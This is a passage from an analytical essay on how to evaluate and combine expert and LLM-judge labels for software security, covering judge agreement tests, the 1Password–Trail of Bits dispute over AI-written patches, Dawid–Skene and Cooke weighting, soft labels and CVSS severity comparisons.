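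Which way the judge errs matters for the third premise. The published agreement rates and kappas together imply that the judge passed 29 of the 50 programs, compared with 30 for the lenient engineer. They also imply that the judge passed 4 of the 18 programs that both engineers rejected, and rejected 1 of the 15 that both passed. Five mistakes are too few to establish a pattern. But in security a wrong pass is usually worse than a wrong rejection, even though both lower an overall agreement rate equally.

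The judge's mistakes also have to be about equally common for every system being compared. Lunghi and colleagues used the judge to compare seven ways of generating code with three models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that worked and that the judge rated secure rose from 52.5% to 66.2% under the best method, which repairs code until an analyser reports no more problems. If the judge is too quick to rate a program secure when a familiar dangerous function disappears, some of that gain is not real. Fifty labelled programs are too few to rule this out, because even spread evenly they would give only two or three for each combination of method and model.

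The first and fourth premises depend on the experts. If the two engineers understood the question differently, no judge could be right by both standards. Low agreement between experts also makes it easier for a judge to agree with them as often as they agree with each other. If two raters guess at random on a yes-or-no question, they agree half the time, and a coin flip agrees with either of them just as often.

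The argument does support the more modest conclusion that, on programs like these, replacing one of the two engineers with the judge would probably not make the labels much less consistent. Someone would have to attack the code to find out whether the labels are correct.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the informal comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, so it wouldn't have worked with two engineers.

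The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the model and that person match the rest. Say three people label a code review comment "useful", "useful" and "noise", and the model labels it "useful". With the third person left out, the model matches both remaining labels and the third person matches neither, so the item counts for the model. With the first person left out, the remaining labels are "useful" and "noise". The model and the first person each match one, so they tie and the item counts for both.

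The model beats a person if its share of wins and ties is significantly larger than the person's share minus a handicap, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half the people, after a correction for testing several of them.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a model that judges code reviews. The benchmark contains 174 proposed code changes, each of which introduced a known defect, usually not a security flaw. A review agent comments on a change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifies each comment as a hit on the defect, another valid suggestion or noise. Three expert developers from the company that built the benchmark labelled 60 comments from one agent. Pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude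 matched the majority label on 71.7% of the comments, but matched all three developers on only 28.3%.

Claude beat none of the three developers when ε was 0.2 or less, two when it was 0.3, and all three when it was 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that Claude is a justified substitute for an individual developer once the cost of human labels is counted.

That conclusion depends on an unusually large handicap in the model's favor. With ε at 0.3 and 60 comments, a model can beat a person even if the person is closer to the others on 15 comments and the model is closer on only 9. When human agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues instead recommend using more items and an ε below 0.1. Claude fails by that standard, but with 60 comments and such inconsistent developers, a judge as good as the developers might easily fail too.

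Pereira and colleagues also had two other models grade the same comments, and the choice of judge mattered a lot for vague questions. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of one agent's comments useful, Claude 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. Their figures for how often that agent found the known defect were much closer, at 25.9%, 21.3% and 23.0%. Under all three judges, every agent found more defects when it criticised and revised its own review. But Claude ranked GPT-5.2's revised reviews first for finding defects, while the other two judges ranked those of the smaller GPT-5-mini first. The human check covered only Claude's grades of comments written by GPT-5.2.

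The test cannot detect a mistake that the judge shares with its human raters, whatever the value of ε. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no and other category labels, the ideal judge under their scoring copies the majority vote. If hurried experts all miss the same flaw, a judge that catches it scores worse on that item than one that also misses it.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. This suits security work, where a memory specialist and a web specialist may see different programs. The test repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half the setups tried. But this test also measures whether the model preserves what the raters have in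 common, including shared mistakes.

### The dispute over AI-written patches

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password reported that AI models cleanly repaired a vulnerability in 26.0% of attempts. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a review of the study and reported that 86% of the patches blocked the attack. Both numbers can be right, because 1Password counted clean repairs and Trail of Bits counted patches that blocked the attack.

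1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws whose proper repair requires changes to several parts of a program. The two models made 6,480 attempts in total, under three working environments and nine prompts for each flaw. The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

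Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper behind the announcement, count a patch as successful only if it closes every known route to the attack and doesn't wrongly change anything else the program does. The figure from Trail of Bits, as Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports it, is for patches that stop the one exploit the researchers supplied. Between these lie other reasonable meanings of "fixed":

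| What counts as fixed | Share of patches | Patches counted |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% | 3,067 |
| The flaw is gone and there is no new one | 46.1% | 6,080 |
| The same, and the program otherwise behaves as before | 26.0% | 6,080 |
| The same, and the repair isn't fragile | about 17% | 6,080 |

The last figure comes from the web page of 1Password's research team, which also reports that more than a third of the patches that fix a flaw are fragile. One example is the patches for a flaw in Spring AI, a Java library, that let an attacker send text the program would run as code. Both models often filtered out certain characters before the text reached the dangerous component, when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. The filter may stop the known attack, but a differently worded one might get through. Two experts could agree on these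 facts and still disagree about whether the flaw is fixed.

Trail of Bits also objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default effort settings instead of the highest. 1Password replied that developers do work with default settings, limited budgets and bad advice, but accepted that its constraints may have made the models perform worse.

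How much the bad advice matters is unclear. 1Password now gives a clean-fix rate of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so on these figures better advice alone wouldn't have changed the results much. But flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that quotes the original paper, gives 65.0% and 15.2%. The two correct-guidance figures presumably cover different sets of prompts. Testing instructions can make a difference. In Northwestern University research described in Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), telling an AI agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

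The grading is another weak point. Each of the two models under test graded its own patches and the other's, and 1Password averaged the grades. According to flyingpenguin, these grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. There were five possible grades, so some mismatches may be between two kinds of failure.

The answer key for one flaw, the Linux bug known as Copy Fail, was wrong. It listed the maintainers' first repair as correct, but that repair contained a mistake that they fixed in the next change. The models repeated the mistake in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. A patch with the mistake could therefore count as clean, which inflates the 26.0% figure, though the restrictive prompts and settings probably lower it.

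Neither company is neutral. 1Password launched its new research team with the study, and one of the study's case studies criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, as Trail of Bits explains in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

Studies of a wider range of bugs suggest the definition of a successful patch explains much of the gap. The Northwestern researchers tested agents on 112 bugs from 84 projects. Patches from the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, close to the 86% from Trail of Bits. But they passed the tests maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. For one PHP bug, a patch could stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input PHP should accept. On PatchBench, which also checks for complete repairs, Wheeler reports that the best agent solved 59% of the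 tasks. These stricter tests can also reject correct patches. At Northwestern, one correct patch failed because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of those patches that are repairs, because a repair must stop the known attack. Many patches that stop it are not repairs, and Wheeler notes that the review itself says so. The figure would be a poor guide to how many patches a maintainer could accept without changes.

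The 26.0% figure supports 1Password's advice that an expert should review such patches before anyone relies on them. It doesn't show how often AI can fix vulnerabilities in general, because the thousands of attempts covered only six deliberately difficult flaws, and results varied widely between them. It also doesn't show that people do better, because nobody gave human programmers the same task under the same conditions.

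### What a benchmark should publish

Critics could recheck 1Password's work because the company released all 6,480 patches, including the ones it had excluded. Most security benchmarks publish only one label for each item, so readers can't tell whether experts agreed on it.

A benchmark should release every rater's label, with an anonymous code for the rater and, where possible, a short reason. It should also give the full agreement table, which shows any difference in strictness. Such a difference can change which detector scores higher. A useless detector that calls every program secure scores 60% against the lenient engineer's labels and 34% against the strict engineer's, while one that calls every program insecure scores 40% and 66%.

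Benchmark developers should also mark disputed items and report every model's score and rank with and without them. Lunghi and colleagues' judge scores 74% against one engineer's answer key and 72% against the other's, but 85% on the programs where the engineers agree. If two models swap ranks when the disputed items are removed, their order depends on a question the experts haven't settled. When a model does the grading, developers should repeat the comparison with several judges, as in CR-Bench-v2.

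Deleting the disputed items and publishing only the cleaner score would be a mistake. Some of these items are bad questions, but others contain difficult flaws that one expert noticed and another missed. Without them, a benchmark would barely test models on the flaws that human reviewers are most likely to miss.

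## Combining several experts' labels

A benchmark can publish every expert's label, but a developer who trains on the labels usually has to combine them into one target per program. The simplest way is to count votes. Other methods give some experts more weight, have the experts discuss their differences, or keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. Most of these methods assume that a right answer exists, which is truer of some security judgements than of others.

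### Majority vote

A majority vote removes mistakes that experts make independently of one another. Suppose each expert mislabels 22% of programs, the rate implied by the two engineers' 66% agreement if their mistakes were random. Three experts get a program wrong when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.22² × 0.78 + 0.22³ = 0.124

Three experts therefore cut the error rate from 22% to about 12%, and five cut it to about 7%. But some programs fool nearly everyone, such as the image parser that stores a caption's length as a number that can be negative. Suppose such programs account for half of each expert's mistakes. They then make up 11% of all programs, and a vote gets them wrong however many experts take part:

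| Experts | Wrong labels if mistakes are independent | Wrong labels if half the mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 15% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 9 | 3% | 11% |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in language models. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

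effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of the items, compared with about 94% if the judges had made the same kinds of mistakes independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In the table above, the experts who share half their mistakes have a correlation of 0.44, so nine of them would be worth two votes.

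Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. In each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes, the two models came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. People may do better, since Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same items, but the estimate doesn't account for individual habits. None of this work involved security experts.

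Suppose three experts rank programs in the same order of risk but differ in strictness, so they draw the line between "secure" and "insecure" in different places. The majority label is then always the label given by the expert whose strictness is in the middle. The vote removes the disagreement by adopting that expert's standard, and replacing a panel member can change that standard.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models decide whether each of 3,133 prompts asked for malicious code or for security knowledge, and required three votes for a label. Every prompt received a label, because five votes on a question with two answers always produce a majority. The models were unanimous on 69.3% of the prompts. The rest include 3–2 splits, which users can tell apart from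 unanimous labels only by checking the agreement data that Young and Moody supply.

### Estimating each expert's errors

If one expert flags almost everything and another rarely flags anything, a flag from the second is better evidence of a flaw. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, accounts for this. For yes-or-no labels, it describes each expert by how often they flag flawed programs and how often they flag safe ones. It assumes that every program has a true label and that, given this label, the experts' mistakes are independent.

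Calculating the experts' rates requires the true labels, and working out the true labels requires the rates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to alternate between the two:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how common flaws are and each expert's two rates.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each program is flawed.
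4. Estimate the rates again, counting a program with a 49% probability as 0.49 of a flawed program and 0.51 of a safe one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of step 3, suppose that 20% of programs are vulnerable. A strict expert flags 90% of vulnerable programs and 40% of safe ones, a lenient expert flags 60% and 5%, and a third expert flags 80% and 20%. The strict and third experts flag one program, and the lenient expert calls it safe.

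The chance that a program is flawed and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0576. The chance that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.0608. The probability that this program is flawed is therefore 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0608), or 49%. The same calculation works for every combination of votes:

| Who says "vulnerable" | Share of programs | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
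| All three | 9% | 96% |
| Lenient and third | 1% | 67% |
| Strict and lenient | 3% | 63% |
| Strict and third | 12% | 49% |
| Lenient only | 2% | 11% |
| Third only | 10% | 7% |
| Strict only | 26% | 6% |
| Nobody | 37% | 0.4% |

If the developer labels every program above 50% as vulnerable, the result differs from a majority vote in only one row, and the overall error rate falls from 10.6% to 10.3%, which hardly justifies the extra work. The probabilities are more useful for identifying which majorities to distrust. Under a majority vote, the 12% of programs in the fourth row would be labeled vulnerable, although about half of them are safe. The developer could ask another expert about those programs, or treat them as vulnerable anyway if a missed flaw would do more harm than a false alarm.

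The gain can be much larger when some raters are poor. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five accurate raters, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong at least half the time. Dawid–Skene recovered the right labels 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote. Without the two worst raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. When raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, it was 8.7 to 10.8 points. Security experts may well do the same, since subtle flaws are easy to overlook. However, simulated raters probably fit Dawid–Skene's assumptions better than real ones do.

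*Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) tested weighting on real security labels, with antivirus products as the raters. It compared the products' verdicts on 279,327 program files with what was known about the files later. A Dawid–Skene-type model predicted the later answer more accurately than any rule that called a file malicious when a fixed number of products flagged it. The result shows that weighting can work on security labels, but not that a small expert panel would supply enough data, because the products scanned far more files than any expert could read.

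### How many labels the estimates need

Dawid–Skene needs at least three raters unless it has outside information. Two raters can label a program in four ways. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns (two rates per rater and the share of flawed programs). Many solutions would therefore fit the two engineers' labels equally well. Three raters provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to fit the model but not to check its assumptions.

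A developer can get round this by supplying some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses only two raters, both language models, to classify code comments, and starts the estimation from 400 examples labelled by people. *VGGSounder* (2025), which combines labels for video and sound, holds the labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses them to estimate each rater's errors. It also starts by treating its in-house experts as if they had already labelled many items correctly. For code, the trusted subset could be flaws that someone has demonstrated with a working attack.

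The accuracy of these estimates also depends on the number of programs. If 20% of 50 programs are flawed, only ten programs show how often the lenient expert catches a flaw. The true rate is 60%, but an estimate from ten programs could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 90%. Getting within 10 points of the true rate would take about 90 flawed programs, or 460 programs in total, and somewhat more in practice because the model must also estimate which programs are flawed. If only 2% of programs were flawed, the same precision would take at least 4,600 programs.

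Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared Dawid–Skene with simple averaging on scores that language models gave to summaries, chatbot replies and translations. With only 50 items, Dawid–Skene matched human ratings less well than averaging did on all three tasks. With the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items, it matched them better on all three. Most of the scores used scales of up to five points, for which Dawid–Skene must estimate up to 20 probabilities per judge. For yes-or-no security labels it must estimate only two, so these labels should require fewer items.

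Labeling more items doesn't help if the experts share mistakes. Suppose two of three experts learned the same faulty rule about when a length check is safe. Because they always agree with each other, the Dawid–Skene model estimates that both are accurate and that the third expert, who is right, makes many errors. A majority vote would also mislabel these programs, but Dawid–Skene would give the third expert's labels less weight on other programs too. In one of Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items and majority vote on 72.0%. In another, Dawid–Skene was more accurate than majority vote by 0.8 points.

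### Severity labels and strictness

Dawid–Skene treats "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" as unrelated categories, so it estimates 12 probabilities for each rater. Ahn's alternative, AGORA, uses their order. It places each item on a continuous scale of quality, or here severity, and estimates where each rater draws the lines between categories and how sharply their ratings respond to real differences. That takes four numbers per rater. On 50 summaries, AGORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.545, compared with 0.518 for the plain average and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene.

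Most of the improvement came from weighting judges by how well they told good items from bad ones. Correcting only for where each judge set the cutoffs between ratings raised the correlation from 0.518 to just 0.527. Every judge had rated every item, so a consistently strict or lenient judge shifted all the averages together and barely affected the ranking. The correction should matter more when different experts label different programs.

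Making raters equally strict can remove a lot of disagreement without making the labels more accurate. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), language models screened people for depression. The better models disagreed 40% of the time, and differences in how often they answered "yes" accounted for 38 of those 40 points. One method of adjusting their scores cut disagreement to 16%, but the typical model then detected only 42% of cases. Persuading strict security experts to be more lenient could likewise increase agreement while letting more vulnerable code pass.

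### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

A developer can test the experts to find out who is reliable, instead of inferring it from their labels. The best-known method is Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use to combine estimates of uncertain quantities. Experts give ranges instead of single numbers, both for the questions of interest and for test questions whose answers the organisers know or will learn. There are typically about ten test questions, according to Cooke and Colson (2015) in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*.

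Each expert is scored on accuracy and on how informative their ranges are, and their weight depends on the product of the two scores. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about nine of the true answers should fall inside them. An expert whose ranges contain only four gets very little weight. So does one who says that an attack's chance of success is between 1% and 99%, which is probably true but too wide to be useful.

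In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from various fields. Weighting experts by their performance on questions with known answers beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies, but the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, which favors performance weights. Colson and Cooke note that a proper test on new questions is rarely possible, so they also split the known-answer questions into a training part and a test part. The case for testing experts at all is stronger than the case for performance weights, because *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

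Security researchers have also used Cooke's method. Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, used it to combine 165 experts' views on how well 24 setups detect attacks. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* applied it to 24 attack scenarios. Both studies used the method because real measurements are expensive, which also makes it hard to check whether the combined answers are right.

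In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues had fifteen experts estimate how often attacks would succeed in a cyber defence exercise, and compared the estimates with the actual outcomes. The estimates were fairly inaccurate, though weighting the experts by their expertise would probably have improved the result.

The same idea works for yes-or-no labels. The best weight for each vote is log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) if flawed and safe programs are equally common, experts make mistakes independently, and each expert is equally likely to err on either kind of program. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The better expert should therefore outvote two of the weaker ones. A simple majority vote of the three would be right 87% of the time, less often than the better expert alone.

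Ten yes-or-no questions are too few to set experts' weights, because each answer gives less information about an expert's skill than a numerical range does. An expert who is right 78% of the time has a 32% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, and a 16% chance of getting six or fewer. With 100 questions, the score would usually fall within about 8 points of the true rate. The questions should also resemble the real work. Experts may remember famous flaws from the news, and a test full of memory errors would give too little weight to a web specialist's opinion of a login page.

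Organisers who don't have time to test experts tend to rely on experience or reputation instead. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013) examines such substitutes in four security surveys with 271 respondents. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise was significantly correlated with accuracy, but agreement with other experts was, with an average correlation of 0.41.

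This gives limited support to weighting experts by how often they agree with the rest. A correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and an expert who notices what everyone else misses will look unreliable. Ahn's results suggest using agreement cautiously. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did better than the plain average on all three tasks, but relying only on the judge that agreed most did worse on two.

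### Discussion and adjudication

In a common arrangement, two experts label each program and a third person, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. If the adjudicator works independently and is no better than the others, the result is the same as a majority vote among three experts. With error rates of 22%, the first two experts disagree on 34% of programs, so the developer pays for an average of 2.34 readings per program instead of 3. Like a majority vote, adjudication doesn't catch mistakes that the first two experts share, because the adjudicator never sees those programs.

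Discussion can let one expert correct a mistaken majority. Suppose four of five experts label the image parser secure, but the fifth notices that a length of −1 gets past the check. A vote would produce the wrong label, 4–1. In a discussion, the fifth expert can show the others the faulty line, and perhaps produce a file that crashes the program. An expert who has found the function that calls the parser can also share that context with others who haven't seen it.

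Discussion between experts works less well when nobody has new evidence. If two experts differ only in strictness, one has to give way, and it may be the junior one. If the senior expert always prevails, the team pays for two experts but gets the senior expert's error rate. Holm and colleagues' 2013 result gives little reason to defer to seniority. Wunder and colleagues likewise found no link between years of using CVSS and accuracy on the disputed questions.

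Experts who discuss their labels can also develop conventions specific to their group, which may be why the two teams that audited the same 70 BigVul functions still differed on what to count as vulnerable.

In a Delphi study, experts usually answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can still share evidence, but it is harder for them to defer to the most senior person. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used such a study to estimate how AI changes the frequency and success of cyberattacks. A labelling team could use the same method for disputed programs. It should keep the labels from before the discussion, because experts may agree afterwards only because some of them gave in.

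### Keeping the spread of votes

A soft label records the split itself. If three of five experts call a program vulnerable, the target is 0.6 instead of 1. For a reward model that predicts a probability p, the loss on a program with vote share q is

−[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

If a model is trained on the share of experts who flagged each program, its loss is smallest when its predicted probability equals that share, so it learns to give intermediate probabilities to programs that divide the experts. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which experts are right. But the share reflects experts' carelessness and strictness as well as real doubt, and a share based on five votes is imprecise. If 60% of all experts would flag a program, a panel of five will often produce a share of 0.4 or 0.8.

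A vote share also differs from the probability that a program is flawed. If one expert in five finds the image parser's overflow and demonstrates it, the vote share is 20%, but the probability of a flaw is practically 100%. In the Dawid–Skene example, every 2–1 vote for "vulnerable" has a vote share of 67%, while the probability of a flaw ranges from 49% to 67%. A developer who wants to predict how experts will react should train on the vote share, and one who wants to predict flaws should train on the probability.

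Averages can hide wide disagreement among experts. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues report estimates that the 15 experts made before the defence exercise. The average estimated chance of success was 86%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, for an attacker with user access and an exploit for a severe flaw, on a machine with a common memory protection. It was 52%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, for an attacker with the same kind of exploit but no user access, on a machine without the protection. The experts were about equally confident in both cases, at 3.5 and 3.3 on a five-point scale, so their stated confidence would not have revealed the disagreement. Some experts asked to give probability distributions instead of single numbers.

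Contested items are common elsewhere too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks with human ratings, including one of code summaries. Depending on the benchmark and the quality being rated, raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on another 3% to 50%. The code raters agreed significantly more with one another than with GPT-4-turbo, both overall and on high-consensus items, but the result could differ on contested items. That is a reason to keep the individual votes even if the training method uses only the majority.

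### More experts per program or more programs

A developer with a budget for 3,000 labels could have one expert label 3,000 programs or have three experts label 1,000. The bound on training with random label errors implies that n labels with error rate e are worth roughly n × (1 − 2e)² correct ones. At an error rate of 22% for each expert, this gives:

| Experts per program | Programs | Wrong labels after voting | Equivalent number of correct labels |
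|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 22% | 940 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12% | 570 |
| 5 | 600 | 7% | 430 |

So if mistakes are random and programs take no effort to prepare, it is better to label more programs once each. But security programs often do take effort, because somebody may have to find a suitable flaw, rebuild an old version of a project and collect the surrounding code. By the same formula, having three experts label each program becomes the better choice once preparing a program takes more than about one and a half times as much effort as labelling it.

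In tests, by contrast, a few strict or lenient experts can shift every score. The two engineers passed 60% and 34% of the programs. If they are typical, an average over two experts has a standard error of about 13 points however many programs they read, and reducing it to 5 points would take around 14 experts. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two people. The problem is less serious when the same experts judge every model and only the differences between models matter.

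*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of offensive or unsafe content. When the analysis accounted for each person's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Giving different batches of items to different groups of raters also added variation, which required a bigger budget to overcome. Few developers could afford 100 security experts per program, but they can avoid giving each expert a separate batch.

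A sensible compromise is to have every expert label the same few hundred randomly chosen programs, and to assign each remaining program to one expert at random. Comparing labels on the shared programs shows which experts are stricter and which make more mistakes, and the remaining programs add variety. For a test, where each wrong label does more damage, the developer could spend more of the budget on shared programs.

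### Whether there is one right answer

A majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model both produce an answer even when the question has no single correct one. Suppose six of ten experts assume that all attackers are outsiders, while the other four also worry about customers who share the server. Each group labels every program correctly by its own standard. Dawid–Skene would probably treat the larger group's view as the truth and produce a plausible but wrong estimate that the other four raise many false alarms.

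This objection doesn't apply to a question that has a definite answer, such as whether a given file makes a given version of the image parser write outside its buffer. One expert who can show it happening should outweigh nine who think it can't. The question of whether the parser is vulnerable also has a definite answer once someone specifies who the attackers are and how the program gets its files.

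The objection is much stronger for severity, because experts who agree on everything an attack would do may still weigh the harms differently. Collecting more labels can show how much they disagree, but it can't resolve the disagreement. A combined severity label therefore depends on someone's decision about how much each harm should count.

Labels that follow a convention can still be a reasonable training target, because models can learn conventions, and a model that applies one consistently is useful to anyone who knows it. CVSS-BERT reproduced CVE issuers' answers well, and *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites work in which language models learned particular issuers' scoring patterns with over 70% accuracy. The same paper finds that scoring habits depend on the type of organisation, so labels should be marked with the organisation whose convention they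 follow.

The developer also has to choose a convention before counting votes. In the CVSS survey, most raters scored Scope differently from FIRST's documents for the two cross-site scripting flaws. The majority is wrong if the target is FIRST's rules, in which case the developer should use the documents, but it is right by definition if the target is what practitioners usually say. A vote among whoever is available, with no stated rules, also follows a convention, but nobody can say what it is, and it changes when the panel does.

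The alternative is to train on a named threat model. The developer asks experts how severe the image parser's overflow is on a server that makes thumbnails of strangers' uploads, and separately how severe it is in a photo viewer that opens only its owner's pictures. The developer then includes the description of the setting with the code in the reward model's input. The same overflow can then be critical in one example and low in another without contradiction. Experts who still disagree are more likely to be disagreeing about facts, which voting, weighting and discussion can help to resolve.

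Labeling each program under a named threat model costs more, because each program may need several labels. Experts will still read some threat descriptions differently. The developer also has to know where the model's code will run, which is hard for a library that could be used in different programs. A named threat model seems clearly better than a pooled severity label when the setting is known. Otherwise, a published convention such as CVSS is a reasonable fallback, as long as the dataset keeps the individual answers so that someone can later recalculate the score for a particular setting.

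## Getting more consistent labels: comparisons, clearer rules and checks by execution

Combining labels is easier when experts disagree less. A developer can often reduce disagreement by asking experts to compare flaws instead of scoring them, or by giving them clearer instructions. For some questions, the developer can run the code and hardly need the experts' opinion.

### Comparing two flaws instead of scoring one

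A strict expert and a lenient one may give the image parser's overflow different scores but still agree that it is worse than a password in a log file. Asking experts to compare flaws removes the effect of consistent differences in strictness, and they don't have to remember what a score of 8 means. Comparisons don't help if a web specialist thinks the password is worse, or if the experts have different attackers in mind.

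*The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2022) describes a tool that builds a ranking from comparisons. The rater sees a new item next to one already in the ranking and says which is more severe, or that they are equal. If the new item is more severe, the tool shows it next to a higher-ranked item, and the process continues until the new item has a place in the ranking. Ranking 65 items took about 190 comparisons, out of 2,080 possible pairs, because the tool infers the rest. For example, if A is more severe than B and B is more severe than C, the rater doesn't have to compare A with C.

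Mell and two other computer security researchers, none of them experienced vulnerability analysts, each made three rankings of the 65 most common sets of answers to the eight CVSS questions. Together, these sets covered 90% of published CVEs. According to the paper, rankings by two different people conflicted on 14.96% of pairs on average, and two rankings by the same person conflicted on 10.58%.

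Those percentages are probably half what they should be. The paper reports an average of 622 conflicts between people and 440 within one person, which are 30% and 21% of the 2,080 pairs. The published percentages match these counts only if each pair is counted twice, for a total of 4,160. The higher figures also fit better with another of Mell's results, that two people's rankings were 43% as far apart as random rankings.

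In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 12 volunteers from the FIRST group that maintains CVSS. These experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs. They put the two items in opposite orders on 14.4% of pairs, and on the other 8.1% one expert called the items equal and the other didn't. Two random rankings without ties would put half of all pairs in opposite orders.

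One expert finished in 43 minutes, when the average was 3.5 hours, and conflicted with the others more than anyone else did. This person offered to redo the ranking more carefully, and the second attempt conflicted with the first on 27.9% of pairs, a higher rate than was usual between two different experts. Another expert had ranked everything backwards. The researchers noticed because this ranking conflicted with the others on 82% of pairs, and they reversed it. A mistake like that would go unnoticed in a labelling project where no two raters saw the same items.

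These results don't show that comparing is easier than scoring, even though they look much better than those of the CVSS survey, where two raters chose the same severity band only 41% of the time. The experts who ranked items were given the CVSS answers, so they never had to decide whether Scope had changed or whether a victim had to do something, the questions that divided the survey's participants. Many of the pairs must also have been easy to compare. On the other hand, one careless answer can misplace an item relative to dozens of others, so the experts' direct answers may have conflicted less often than their rankings did.

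A fair test would have the same experts both score and compare the same flaws, using the same descriptions. Neither study did this, and Mell assumes that experts can compare two items accurately.

Comparisons can also take a lot of time. Ranking 1,000 flaws this way takes up to about 9,000 comparisons, or fewer if many flaws are equal. The CVSS experts needed about a minute for each comparison, which would come to 150 hours per person, and they were comparing only short lists of answers. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study took nine minutes to compare two programs, and at that rate the ranking would take 1,350 hours. A reward model doesn't need a complete ranking, though, so experts could compare each program with just two or three others.

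### How expert comparisons became CVSS scores

Mell and colleagues used the 12 rankings to test the CVSS formula. They merged the rankings by majority vote. If one expert said that A was worse and another said that B was worse, the two votes became one vote for "equal". They then looked for a set of scores that respects the merged ranking and is as close as possible to the formula's scores. The two sets differ by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

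The formula therefore represents the group's merged opinion well, but these figures may understate how much individual members disagree with it. Suppose four experts think a certain crash is worse than a certain leak, four think the opposite, and two call them equal. The rule turns this split into a unanimous six votes for "equal". Mell and colleagues reason that if experts can't agree, the two flaws are probably close in severity. That makes sense when experts are unsure, but not when they hold firm and opposite views about which harm matters more.

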